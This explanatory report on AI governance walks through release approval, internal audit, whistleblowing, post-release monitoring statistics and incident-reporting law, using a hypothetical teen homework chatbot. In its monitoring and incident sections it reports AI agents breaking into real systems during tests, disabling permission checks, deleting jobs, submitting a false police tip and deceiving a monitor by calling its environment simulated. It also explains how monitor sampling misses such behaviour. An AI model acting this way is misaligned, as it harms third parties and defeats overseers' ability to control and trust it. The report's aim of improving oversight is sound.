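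OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. Problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality flaws can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only indirect or qualitative and A/B test results look good. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

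These changes address the failure, since testers previously had no formal way to stop a launch when they had doubts. A company can't cancel every launch over a tester's bad feeling, but it can hold an update for a few days and write a test for the tester's concern. However, OpenAI doesn't say who approved the update, writing only that "we decided to launch." It also doesn't say who will judge whether a qualitative warning is serious enough to block the next one.

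### Internal audit

An internal auditor could have found this weakness without retesting GPT-4o, by sampling earlier launches and checking what happened each time a tester objected. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that independent checks at the largest developers included this kind of review. Most covered particular model capabilities or information security, not whether a company followed its own safety framework.

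The paper sets out four design choices, of which scope is the most basic. An audit of the model checks, for example, whether dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behaviour. This is the most direct option, but it is expensive and its findings go out of date fastest. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls and monitoring. It can show whether the company would notice a successful attack, but not how often attacks succeed.

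Auditing governance means checking who makes decisions and whether they follow the rules. This kind of audit costs the least and its findings stay valid the longest, but auditors can miss bad practice when the paperwork is good. Gomez and colleagues give the example of the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

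A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Employees know the systems and keep confidential information inside the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it knows less about the company and needs access to sensitive material. The paper favours an internal chief audit executive who brings in specialists when necessary. A company can also change its approach over time, as the British bank Monzo did between 2018 and 2024, when it moved from fully outsourced audit to a mixture and then to a largely in-house team.

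How often to audit is harder to settle. Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. According to the paper, major frontier models are released roughly 110 days apart, so about three could come out between annual audits. More frequent audits take up more of the time of the engineers and safety staff who have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits for governance, extra ones for fast-changing risks and automated checks for systems. Even a "rapid" review takes six to eight weeks, so internal audit can improve the next release decision but is too slow to correct one that is already going wrong. OpenAI, for example, launched and withdrew its GPT-4o update within a week.

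The remaining choice is what auditors may see. The table applies the paper's four types of information to Fernhill.

| Information | Example at Fernhill | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation chart, board minutes | Who is supposed to decide |
| Procedural | Release checklist, test methods | Whether the procedure is well designed |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Whether staff follow it |
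| Technical | System logs, test results | Whether the filter and other technical controls work |

Giving auditors more useful types of access also makes a leak more dangerous. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Companies can limit this danger without refusing access. OpenAI, for example, gave the testing organisation Apollo Research temporary, restricted access to the internal reasoning of two models. If auditors don't get enough access, Gomez and colleagues want them to offer only limited assurance and explain why.

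The paper's ratings of costs and benefits are reasoned judgements based on auditing standards and other industries, and it doesn't measure whether internal audit has prevented harm at an AI company. For release decisions, though, the cheapest option, a governance audit, seems a sensible place to start. It could use interviews and incident records to establish whether the company answers objections, without needing access to a model's weights.

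### Products built on another company's model

OpenAI built GPT-4o and ran ChatGPT, so it could find the problem and withdraw the update itself. For Fernhill's chatbot, the developer decides whether its model is fit for general release, and Fernhill decides whether a product based on it is fit for teenagers. If the developer later updates the model, Fernhill's pupils could be talking to a version that nobody at Fernhill approved.

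The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice* gives some help to companies like Fernhill. Developers that sign it must supply documentation to companies that build on their models. They must also answer those companies' requests for further information needed to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, subject to protections for trade secrets. They have 14 days to answer, unless circumstances are exceptional. Two dangerous replies a day get past Fernhill's filter, so 28 more could get through during a 14-day wait. Fernhill therefore needs the authority and the technical means to switch the chatbot off without waiting for the developer.

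Fernhill may take on more duties if it trains the model further on its own data. A company that modifies a model can become the legal provider of the modified version, although its duties under this chapter then cover only the modification.

*Approaches to Responsible Governance of GenAI in Organizations* (Joshi, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing governance frameworks and found that managing the risks of other companies' AI was still an unresolved problem. Many of the frameworks also don't make clear who is accountable for what. In Fernhill's case, the developer might assume that any company serving children tests for self-harm, while Fernhill might assume that the developer already has.

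A contract can close part of this gap. Fernhill could ask for a fixed model version, notice before any change and an emergency contact, and could agree to report dangerous replies to the developer. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get all this, and would then have to rerun its own tests regularly to detect changes.

Some uses of AI never reach a release decision. Joshi and colleagues warn about "shadow AI", tools that employees use without the organisation's approval. If Fernhill's support staff paste pupils' messages into another chatbot to draft replies, there is no file or signature, and nobody has accepted the risk.

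### Staff who report a skipped procedure

Suppose the head of product launches photo uploads without the safety lead's review, and an engineer notices. If Fernhill's engineers can report this only to the head of product, the engineer will probably keep quiet.

Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously and choose between recipients, including at least one executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, protecting the people who make them from retaliation and updating the board every quarter, including on reports it could not substantiate. It also promises that non-disparagement clauses, which stop people criticising an employer, will not prevent current or former staff from raising safety concerns.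 A February 2026 update added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

The *Code of Practice* treats similar protections as signs of a healthy risk culture. Its examples include telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, surveying them anonymously on whether they feel able to raise concerns, and not retaliating against those who inform the authorities about systemic risks. Because these are only examples, developers have some freedom over which indicators they use. California's SB 53 legally prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, but its AI-specific provisions cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who learns that a colleague skipped a review may have to rely on general employment law.

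A reporting channel also works best when someone has broken a written rule. The testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly off had no breach to report, because OpenAI's process allowed it to launch the model despite their doubts. They needed a right to object before the launch and to get an answer from whoever approved it.

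## How systems are monitored after release

Once its chatbot is in use, Fernhill can check its guess that one conversation in a thousand involves a pupil in crisis. But the chatbot has two million conversations a day, nearly all about homework, and people can read only a tiny share of them.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST in March as NIST AI 800-4, defines monitoring as any measurement of an AI system, continuous or not, after it goes into at least partial working use. Under that definition, Fernhill's trial with a tenth of its pupils already needs monitoring. The definition excludes broader measurements, such as how many schools adopt AI. The report sorts monitoring into six categories, which overlap somewhat.

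| Category | What it measures | Example at Fernhill |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of maths answers that are wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Whether the filter fails under exam-season traffic |
| Human factors | How people interact with the system | Whether pupils grow dependent on the chatbot |
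| Security | Vulnerability to attack and misuse | Prompts that pupils share to get past the filter |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and rules | Whether Fernhill deletes pupils' data on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Whether pupils ask their teachers fewer questions |

NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from its AI Consortium. It also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the statements from both sources by theme. The result is a good overview of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how well companies monitor their systems.

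The practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and tools, and often didn't know what to measure or what to do when they found an anomaly. They rarely had reliable answers to compare a system's outputs with. Companies share little of what they find, partly because disclosure can hurt them. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Researchers may therefore have neglected them, which would be a serious omission for a chatbot used by teenagers.

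### From log to correction

Monitoring a chatbot involves logging, automated flagging, sampling, human review, escalation and correction. Fernhill should log each conversation along with the versions of the model and the filter, the filter's score and any action that followed. If it leaves out the score, it can't tell later whether the filter misjudged a reply or wasn't running.

Some contractor chats at Anthropic ran without its bioweapon filters. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have flagged, The Next Web reported. Anthropic could investigate only because it still had the raw transcripts. It had a Claude model read every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30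 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Reading flagged transcripts can't show how many bad ones the model failed to flag.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the security blog's commentary, describes another case, in which Anthropic neither logged nor monitored an employee's AI use. An agent working for this employee started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were gone. According to the commentary, Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record that could confirm this.

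Automated flagging works best for harms already identified. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. Of these, 12,614 came from matching a file's digital fingerprint to a known abuse image, and 2,018 came from a classifier for previously unknown images. Fernhill has no list of known dangerous sentences to match, so it depends on a classifier.

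Monitoring also needs a random sample, because a classifier flags only the kinds of problem it can recognise. Sampling rates vary widely even within a company. Anthropic's monitors check all the output of some common agent tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools and about 0.02% of the rest. According to the commentary, the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If a monitor picks requests independently at that rate, it has a 2% chance of seeing any part of a misdeed that takes ten requests. The chance rises to 86% for a misdeed that takes 1,000 requests, but the two or so requests the monitor sees may look harmless.

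Human reviewers then judge the flagged and sampled conversations. They need the labelling rules that Fernhill wrote before release, but even experts with clear guidance disagree. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies to people in distress, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). How good that rate is depends on how common bad replies were. Two reviewers who each call a random fifth of replies undesirable would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²).

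Escalation means passing a finding to someone who can act on it. Fernhill might require reviewers to contact a school's safeguarding lead within an hour if a pupil seems to be in immediate danger, and to send every dangerous reply to its own safety lead the same day. It should also decide in advance how many dangerous replies would make it reconsider the release. Whoever receives alerts, including overnight, needs the authority to switch the chatbot off.

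The right correction depends on the cause. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Bans make sense against people who misuse a model, but Fernhill would do harm by banning a suicidal pupil. It would do better to change the model's instructions or the filter, add the failed conversation to its release tests and measure again.

### Why most flags are wrong

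Fernhill wants to find every conversation in which a pupil may be in danger, including those the chatbot handled well. Suppose 0.15% of one million conversations qualify, slightly more than Fernhill assumed before release. Fernhill's classifier flags 95% of these and correctly clears 99% of the rest.

| | Pupil may be in danger | No sign of danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 | 11,410 |
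| Cleared | 75 | 988,515 | 988,590 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 12.5% of the flags are correct (1,425 out of 11,410). The classifier wrongly flags just 1% of harmless conversations, but there are so many of them that false flags outnumber correct ones seven to one.

One million conversations is half a day's traffic. If a reviewer needs five minutes per flag, reviewing a full day's flags takes about 1,900 hours, which is the work of roughly 238 people on eight-hour shifts.

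Fernhill could run a second classifier on the flagged conversations. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and removes 95% of the false ones, about 1,780 flags remain, of which 72% are correct, and 37 reviewers could check a day's flags. But the two classifiers together would miss about 218 pupils in every million conversations, up from 75 with the first alone. These figures hold only if the two classifiers make unrelated errors. If both were trained on the same examples, the same slang could cause errors in both.

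The response to a flag should depend on how reliable it is. A flag that is right one time in eight is probably good enough for the chatbot to ask a pupil how she is feeling, but it would be a poor reason to phone her parents.

The problem is far worse for rarer harms. In the earlier example, a dangerous reply occurs in about one conversation in 100,000. If a classifier for those replies had the same error rates, only about one in every 1,050 flags would be correct.

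The number of flags is also a bad estimate of how common a harm is. Fernhill's classifier flags 1.14% of conversations, over seven times the true rate. The company can correct for this if it knows the classifier's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

With the figures above, that gives (1.141% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%), or 0.15%. If the false alarm rate is really 1.1%, the same number of flags implies a true rate of 0.044%, less than a third as high. Fernhill could easily misjudge the false alarm rate by that tenth of a percentage point.

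### What a random sample can show

Fernhill also wants to know how many pupils in danger the classifier misses, so reviewers read a random sample of the conversations it cleared. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no pupil in danger.

If the true rate of missed cases is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. This gives the 3/*n* limit, or "rule of three", that Fernhill used for its clean trials before release.

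For a sample of 3,000 conversations, the limit is 0.1%. The classifier cleared 988,590 conversations, so as many as 989 missed cases could remain among them. The true number in this example is 75, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of those about 80% of the time, so finding none is weak evidence that the classifier missed nothing.

Fernhill can't apply the rule to conversations that users complained about because, like red-team attacks, they aren't a random sample. But it can sample more heavily from conversations where it expects trouble, such as those late at night, if it gives them proportionately less weight in the overall estimate.

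Fernhill can test its release threshold properly once it has conversations with real pupils instead of testers. It meets the threshold of 30,000 clean conversations if reviewers read 500 randomly chosen crisis conversations a day for 60 days and find no dangerous reply.

Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. If Fernhill tests every week whether the failure rate has risen, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that overseers should treat monitoring as a statistical problem from the start, by specifying a limit and using noisy and incomplete data to keep estimating the risk that the system has broken it. They concede that the limit is often the weak point, because safety is much less well defined than, for example,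 some legal tests of discrimination.

Fernhill also has to monitor its classifier. Slang changes, so a classifier trained on last year's conversations will gradually miss more of the conversations it should flag. The number of flags then falls, just as it would if pupils' wellbeing had improved. Fernhill can tell which has happened only by checking the random sample of cleared conversations.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

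In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress.

| Sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

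ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, from which the Australian Psychological Society estimated that about 1.2 million people showed signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania. The same calculation gives 1.2 million for emotional attachment. Some people show more than one sign, so adding the three figures would count them more than once.

OpenAI's definitions affected all these figures. The share of users counts only those who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. A user who hints that she wishes she were dead would count only toward the second figure, so 0.15% probably underestimates the share of users with suicidal thoughts. For emotional reliance, OpenAI had to distinguish healthy use from attachment that harms a person's relationships, wellbeing or ability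 to meet obligations. A company that defined the difference another way could get a very different number from the same conversations.

OpenAI says it accepts some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, and compares this to testing for a rare disease. It also warns that small differences in method can change the results significantly and that its later figures may not be comparable with these. A future estimate of 0.10% therefore wouldn't necessarily mean that fewer users were in danger.

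The weekly figures don't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share could be anywhere from 0.15%, if the same people showed suicidal signs every week, to 7.8%, if they were different people each week.

More importantly, the figures describe users, not ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut replies that fell short of its own rules on suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it doesn't give the starting rate. The rate could have dropped from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad replies. OpenAI also tested the updated model on more than 1,000 conversations chosen because models tend to fail them. The model followed the rules 91% of the time, up from 77%, but its 9% failure rate on these hard cases isn't an estimate of failures in ordinary use.

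### Studying conversations in groups

Companies can also look for patterns without having staff read individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations, groups similar ones and shows analysts a description of each group. It leaves out groups that come from too few people, because their descriptions could identify someone.

This approach can reveal uses that nobody thought to write a rule for. Fernhill might discover that thousands of pupils use the homework chatbot to rehearse telling a parent about self-harm. A classifier for dangerous replies would not have found this, and the discovery would be a good reason to write better guidance for the model.

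Its privacy protection also limits what it can find. If Fernhill hides every group with fewer than 50 pupils, it won't see a dangerous challenge that 12 pupils are sharing. A description of a group also doesn't help staff reach a particular pupil. Clio's creators, whom Rao and colleagues quote, call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. They also acknowledge that Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended, that chat data doesn't reveal the full effects on society, and that patterns in one company's product may not hold in another's.

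Removing names doesn't always protect someone, because a timestamp and a few details can still identify them, especially in a school where everyone knows who was absent on a given day.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies publish. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which the company chose research groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR and worked with them to study how people use Claude.

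### Anthropic's search for missed incidents

The four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents within a day. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months, as Rep. Casar's office pointed out in a letter to the company. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either.

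Anthropic had used AI agents to search the records because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agents missed a set of transcripts of runs that also had internet access. Staff found this set in August while gathering records for METR's independent investigation, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

| Search | Transcripts covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
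| July | About 141,000 | Three incidents |
| August | A set that the July search missed | A fourth incident |
| Reported on 9 September | About 481 million | The same four, and no others as severe |

For the largest search, Anthropic included records from many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, from model training, and from agents working for other agents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them.

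A search can fail because a record isn't in the collection, because the initial scan misses it, or because the reviewer misjudges it. The July search failed for the first reason, which readers could not have known from the figure 141,006. Covering 481 million transcripts made that failure much less likely to recur, but did little to prevent misjudgement, which is a danger when one model reviews another's work.

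Anthropic's own tests show that danger. In the incident where Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library, one of Anthropic's monitoring models, which checks records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated that claim as true. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

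Sampling would have made the problem worse. If a monitor checks 0.2% of actions and flags 1% of those it checks, it has about a 2% chance of flagging anything in a run of 1,000 actions. If it flags 50% of those it checks, the chance is 63%.

The September search found the four known incidents again, which is a useful but limited check on the method. Even if the four were a random sample of all such incidents, a method that finds only 47% of incidents would find all four about 5% of the time. They weren't a random sample, because all four came from tests built by the same outside company and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. The search is good evidence that there weren't dozens of similar break-ins, but it can't rule out one of a different kind.

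Its result also covered only incidents of "similar or worse severity". On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour that Anthropic considers significantly less severe, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact.

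Searching old records can reveal harm only after it has happened. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that real-time monitoring of its test logs would have helped it find the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announces that the company has since introduced monitors that halt a test or training run when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitors reliably caught the behaviour when Anthropic tried them on the incidents. That is encouraging, but the company built them after the incidents to detect this sort of escape, so they could perform worse on a new kind of failure.

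### What developers cannot see

When people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer doesn't receive their conversations and so can't monitor how they use it. A participant in NIST's workshops called such models "impossible to retract", and Rao and colleagues list tracking their later effects as an unsolved problem. If Fernhill used a downloaded model, it could still monitor its own pupils, but nobody would monitor a teenager who ran the same model on a laptop.

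Some business customers pay for a service in which the developer keeps none of their data. The developer can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't connect requests that look harmless on their own. For example, someone planning a cyberattack might ask about one weakness on Monday and another on Thursday. According to the commentary on Anthropic's risk report, the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Anthropic says it has caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests. The commentary predicts that some highly regulated customers will object, which is reasonable because stored conversations can leak.

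Much of the harm also happens after the conversation ends. If a pupil in crisis stops writing, she may have called a friend or hurt herself, and the chat log looks the same either way. Logs are even less useful for detecting slow harms such as dependence, which may affect thousands of people without being visible in any one of them.

Fernhill could ask pupils directly, but pop-up surveys get skewed responses. Suppose 5% of pupils are unhappy with the chatbot, and 20% of them answer, compared with 1% of the others. Just over half of the answers would then come from unhappy pupils. Regular conversations with school counsellors would probably tell Fernhill more, because counsellors also see pupils who never mention their problems to the chatbot.

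### The EU Code's monitoring measure

The safety chapter of the EU Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to keep monitoring their models after release. They must gather information to help them judge whether the systemic risks are still acceptable and whether the report they gave the AI Office needs an update. Separate rules cover how they report serious incidents.

The Code lets developers choose their methods but gives examples. Several could draw on information outside the developer's own logs, such as anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and code libraries for signs of misuse. Others include user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of a model's inputs and outputs. Developers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, so that finding problems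 doesn't depend on the developer alone.

The measure deals with systemic risks, so it covers harm to suicidal teenagers only if the developer has put that risk on its list. It also sets no sampling rate and no minimum share of harms that monitoring must catch. One developer could check all of its traffic and another 0.2%, and both could argue that their monitoring was appropriate.

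## How incidents are defined, reported and acted on

A boy who used Fernhill's chatbot dies by suicide, and his school asks whether the chatbot played any part. Staff find a conversation from two days earlier in which a reply that the filter missed encouraged him to harm himself. Fernhill has to work out whether the law requires a report, who must file it and by when, and then what to change.

### What counts as an incident

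The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has the broadest official definition of an AI incident. It covers any event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of people's rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with those in newer laws. The OECD calls an event a hazard if it could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026).

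The EU AI Act defines "serious incidents" with a similar list but a higher threshold. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, disruption of infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, and near misses don't count. Article 73 requires companies that put high-risk systems on the market to report these incidents to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the AI Office, and the Code of Practice explains how.

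California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025):

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, as the Act defines it, turns into actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
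- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone is hurt. New York's RAISE Act uses the same four kinds (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). An earlier version of the act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

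### One death under each rule

The table applies these rules to the boy's death, assuming that the chatbot contributed to it.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit for the first report | Must anyone report the death? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD definition | Nobody, since it creates no duty | None | No, though it counts as an incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Companies that market high-risk systems, to national authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Only if the chatbot is high-risk |
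| EU Code of Practice | Developers that sign it, to the AI Office | The Act's limits, plus 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, the model's developer, if its model is capable enough for the Code to apply |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers, to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers, to a state financial regulator | 72 hours | No |

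A chatbot that only helps with homework probably isn't high-risk, so Fernhill may not have to report a child's death under any of these rules. The model's developer may have to report the death to the EU, but not to California or New York, because one death falls far short of what those states define as a catastrophic risk.

Suppose a frontier model disables its developer's monitoring during ordinary office work and lies about it, but causes no harm. This isn't a serious incident under the AI Act because it led to none of the harms listed in the Act's definition. California and New York require a report if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Both states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours when a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury.

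The Code requires far more detail than the state laws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), developers must describe the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and any corrective action. They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. California's form covers the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report under the Act isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file.

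The Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, so providers of many of the systems that Article 73 was written for may not have to report serious incidents for another year or more.

### When the clock starts

The AI Act gives a company at most ten days to report a death, but it can be unclear when the ten days start. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a compliance guide, starts the count once the company knows of the incident and has established at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm. Article 73 itself counts its outer limits from the day the company becomes aware of the serious incident. If a school tells the company about a death on 8 March and the company confirms the link to its system on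 16 March, the report could be due on either 18 or 26 March. Filing early is safer, since the Act accepts an incomplete first report.

New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. The second condition should stop a developer from delaying the deadline by putting off its formal decision, although the law doesn't explicitly state that the earlier date applies. California's 15-day deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, but SB 53 doesn't define "discovering".

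Suppose engineers have strong evidence on 4 March that a model deceived its monitors, and a committee confirms it on 12 March. In New York, the report would be due by 7 March if the deadline is counted from the engineers' evidence. A developer in California could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee confirmed it, and wait until 27 March to report.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

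In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*, both from October 2026, describe the case. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

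The tip was one of the unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. Some of those websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

On the published facts, the tip doesn't seem to meet any of the definitions that carry a legal deadline, because nobody was hurt and the model wasn't deceiving its developer. It was still a near miss, since a false lead in a murder case could cause detectives to pursue an innocent person. A shorter deadline would also have barely reduced the delay if most of it came before anyone noticed the tip. If a company took seven weeks to discover such a tip and another week to tell the police, New York's 72-hour limit would shorten the 56-day delay by four days.

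The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report from 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may test how far the AI Act covers such incidents.

By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. That would be odd for the organisations whose systems the models entered, since they suffer the same damage whether or not the model was being tested. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,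 whichever is higher.

### Triage and what should change

Most reports that reach Fernhill won't involve a death. Triage means separating false alarms from genuine incidents and giving each incident a severity level, so that it reaches the right people quickly. Sidhu and colleagues find no standard way of classifying AI incidents, so one company may rate an incident "severe" that another would rate "moderate". Singer and colleagues list triage among the choices California still has to make in implementing SB 53.

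Fernhill would do better to rate an incident's severity by the worst plausible outcome, the number of pupils exposed and whether the problem is still going on, instead of by known injuries alone. Suppose its filter fails for a day, 20 dangerous replies reach pupils, and the company hears of no injury. This incident would rank last on a scale of known injuries, but the other criteria would put it near the top, and somebody would start contacting schools that day. Other high-risk fields collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues know of no widely used system that does this for AI.

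An incident should then change the risk estimate. Fernhill's release threshold was one dangerous reply in 10,000 crisis conversations, or six a month at its current traffic. If reviewers confirm 12 in one month, the rate is probably above the threshold, because a true average of six would produce 12 or more in only about 2% of months. The real number is probably higher than 12, because reviewers don't find everything.

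Whether the harm policy should change depends on whether the reply broke it. The reply to the boy clearly did, so the policy was right and the filter failed. If the boy had instead been the pupil with the biology question, the content rule would have allowed the reply. Fernhill could have tested its chatbot against that rule for years without finding anything wrong, so it would have to reconsider the rule.

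Finally, Fernhill should add the conversation and reworded versions of it to the release tests, and withhold some of those versions from the engineers who fix the model. Otherwise a pass may show only that the model has learned to handle one boy's exact words.

### Reports that are hard to compare

Regulators could learn much more from many incidents than from one, but only if the reports are comparable. Sidhu and colleagues found that the main reporting forms collect different information. The Commission asks for the exact product, down to its software version, while the OECD focuses more on how people were using it and how autonomous it was. The Commission also asks for an end date without specifying whether this is when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. Its form covers only harm to users, which is too narrow for a case like Grok's, where the children in the altered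 photographs didn't need to be users.

Even counting incidents is difficult. If one bad update leads the chatbot to give 50 pupils the same dangerous reply, Fernhill could report one incident or 50. Sidhu and colleagues treat this as an open problem, and trace much of the variation between forms to a lack of agreement on what reports are for. A form meant to explain causes needs far more technical detail than one meant to flag cases for investigation. They also describe a dispute over how much companies should report. Some researchers want them to report every incident and near miss, because harms that look trivial one at a time can be severe in total, but regulators would then have to read all those reports.

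The public sees little of what companies report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the AI Act go to different authorities and nobody has a mandate to combine or publish them. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Both states must produce yearly summaries without names, starting in January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York. Researchers therefore depend mostly on databases of incidents that reached the news.

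### The study of 480 incidents

One of these is the AI Incident Database, which volunteers fill mainly with news articles. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, used it to study whether reports of AI failures contain evidence that companies met the duties in the AI Act, NIST's framework and the EU's data protection law. From 1,365 records they selected 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, deliberate misuse and copyright disputes. They then used a program to search the reports for signs of each duty being met.

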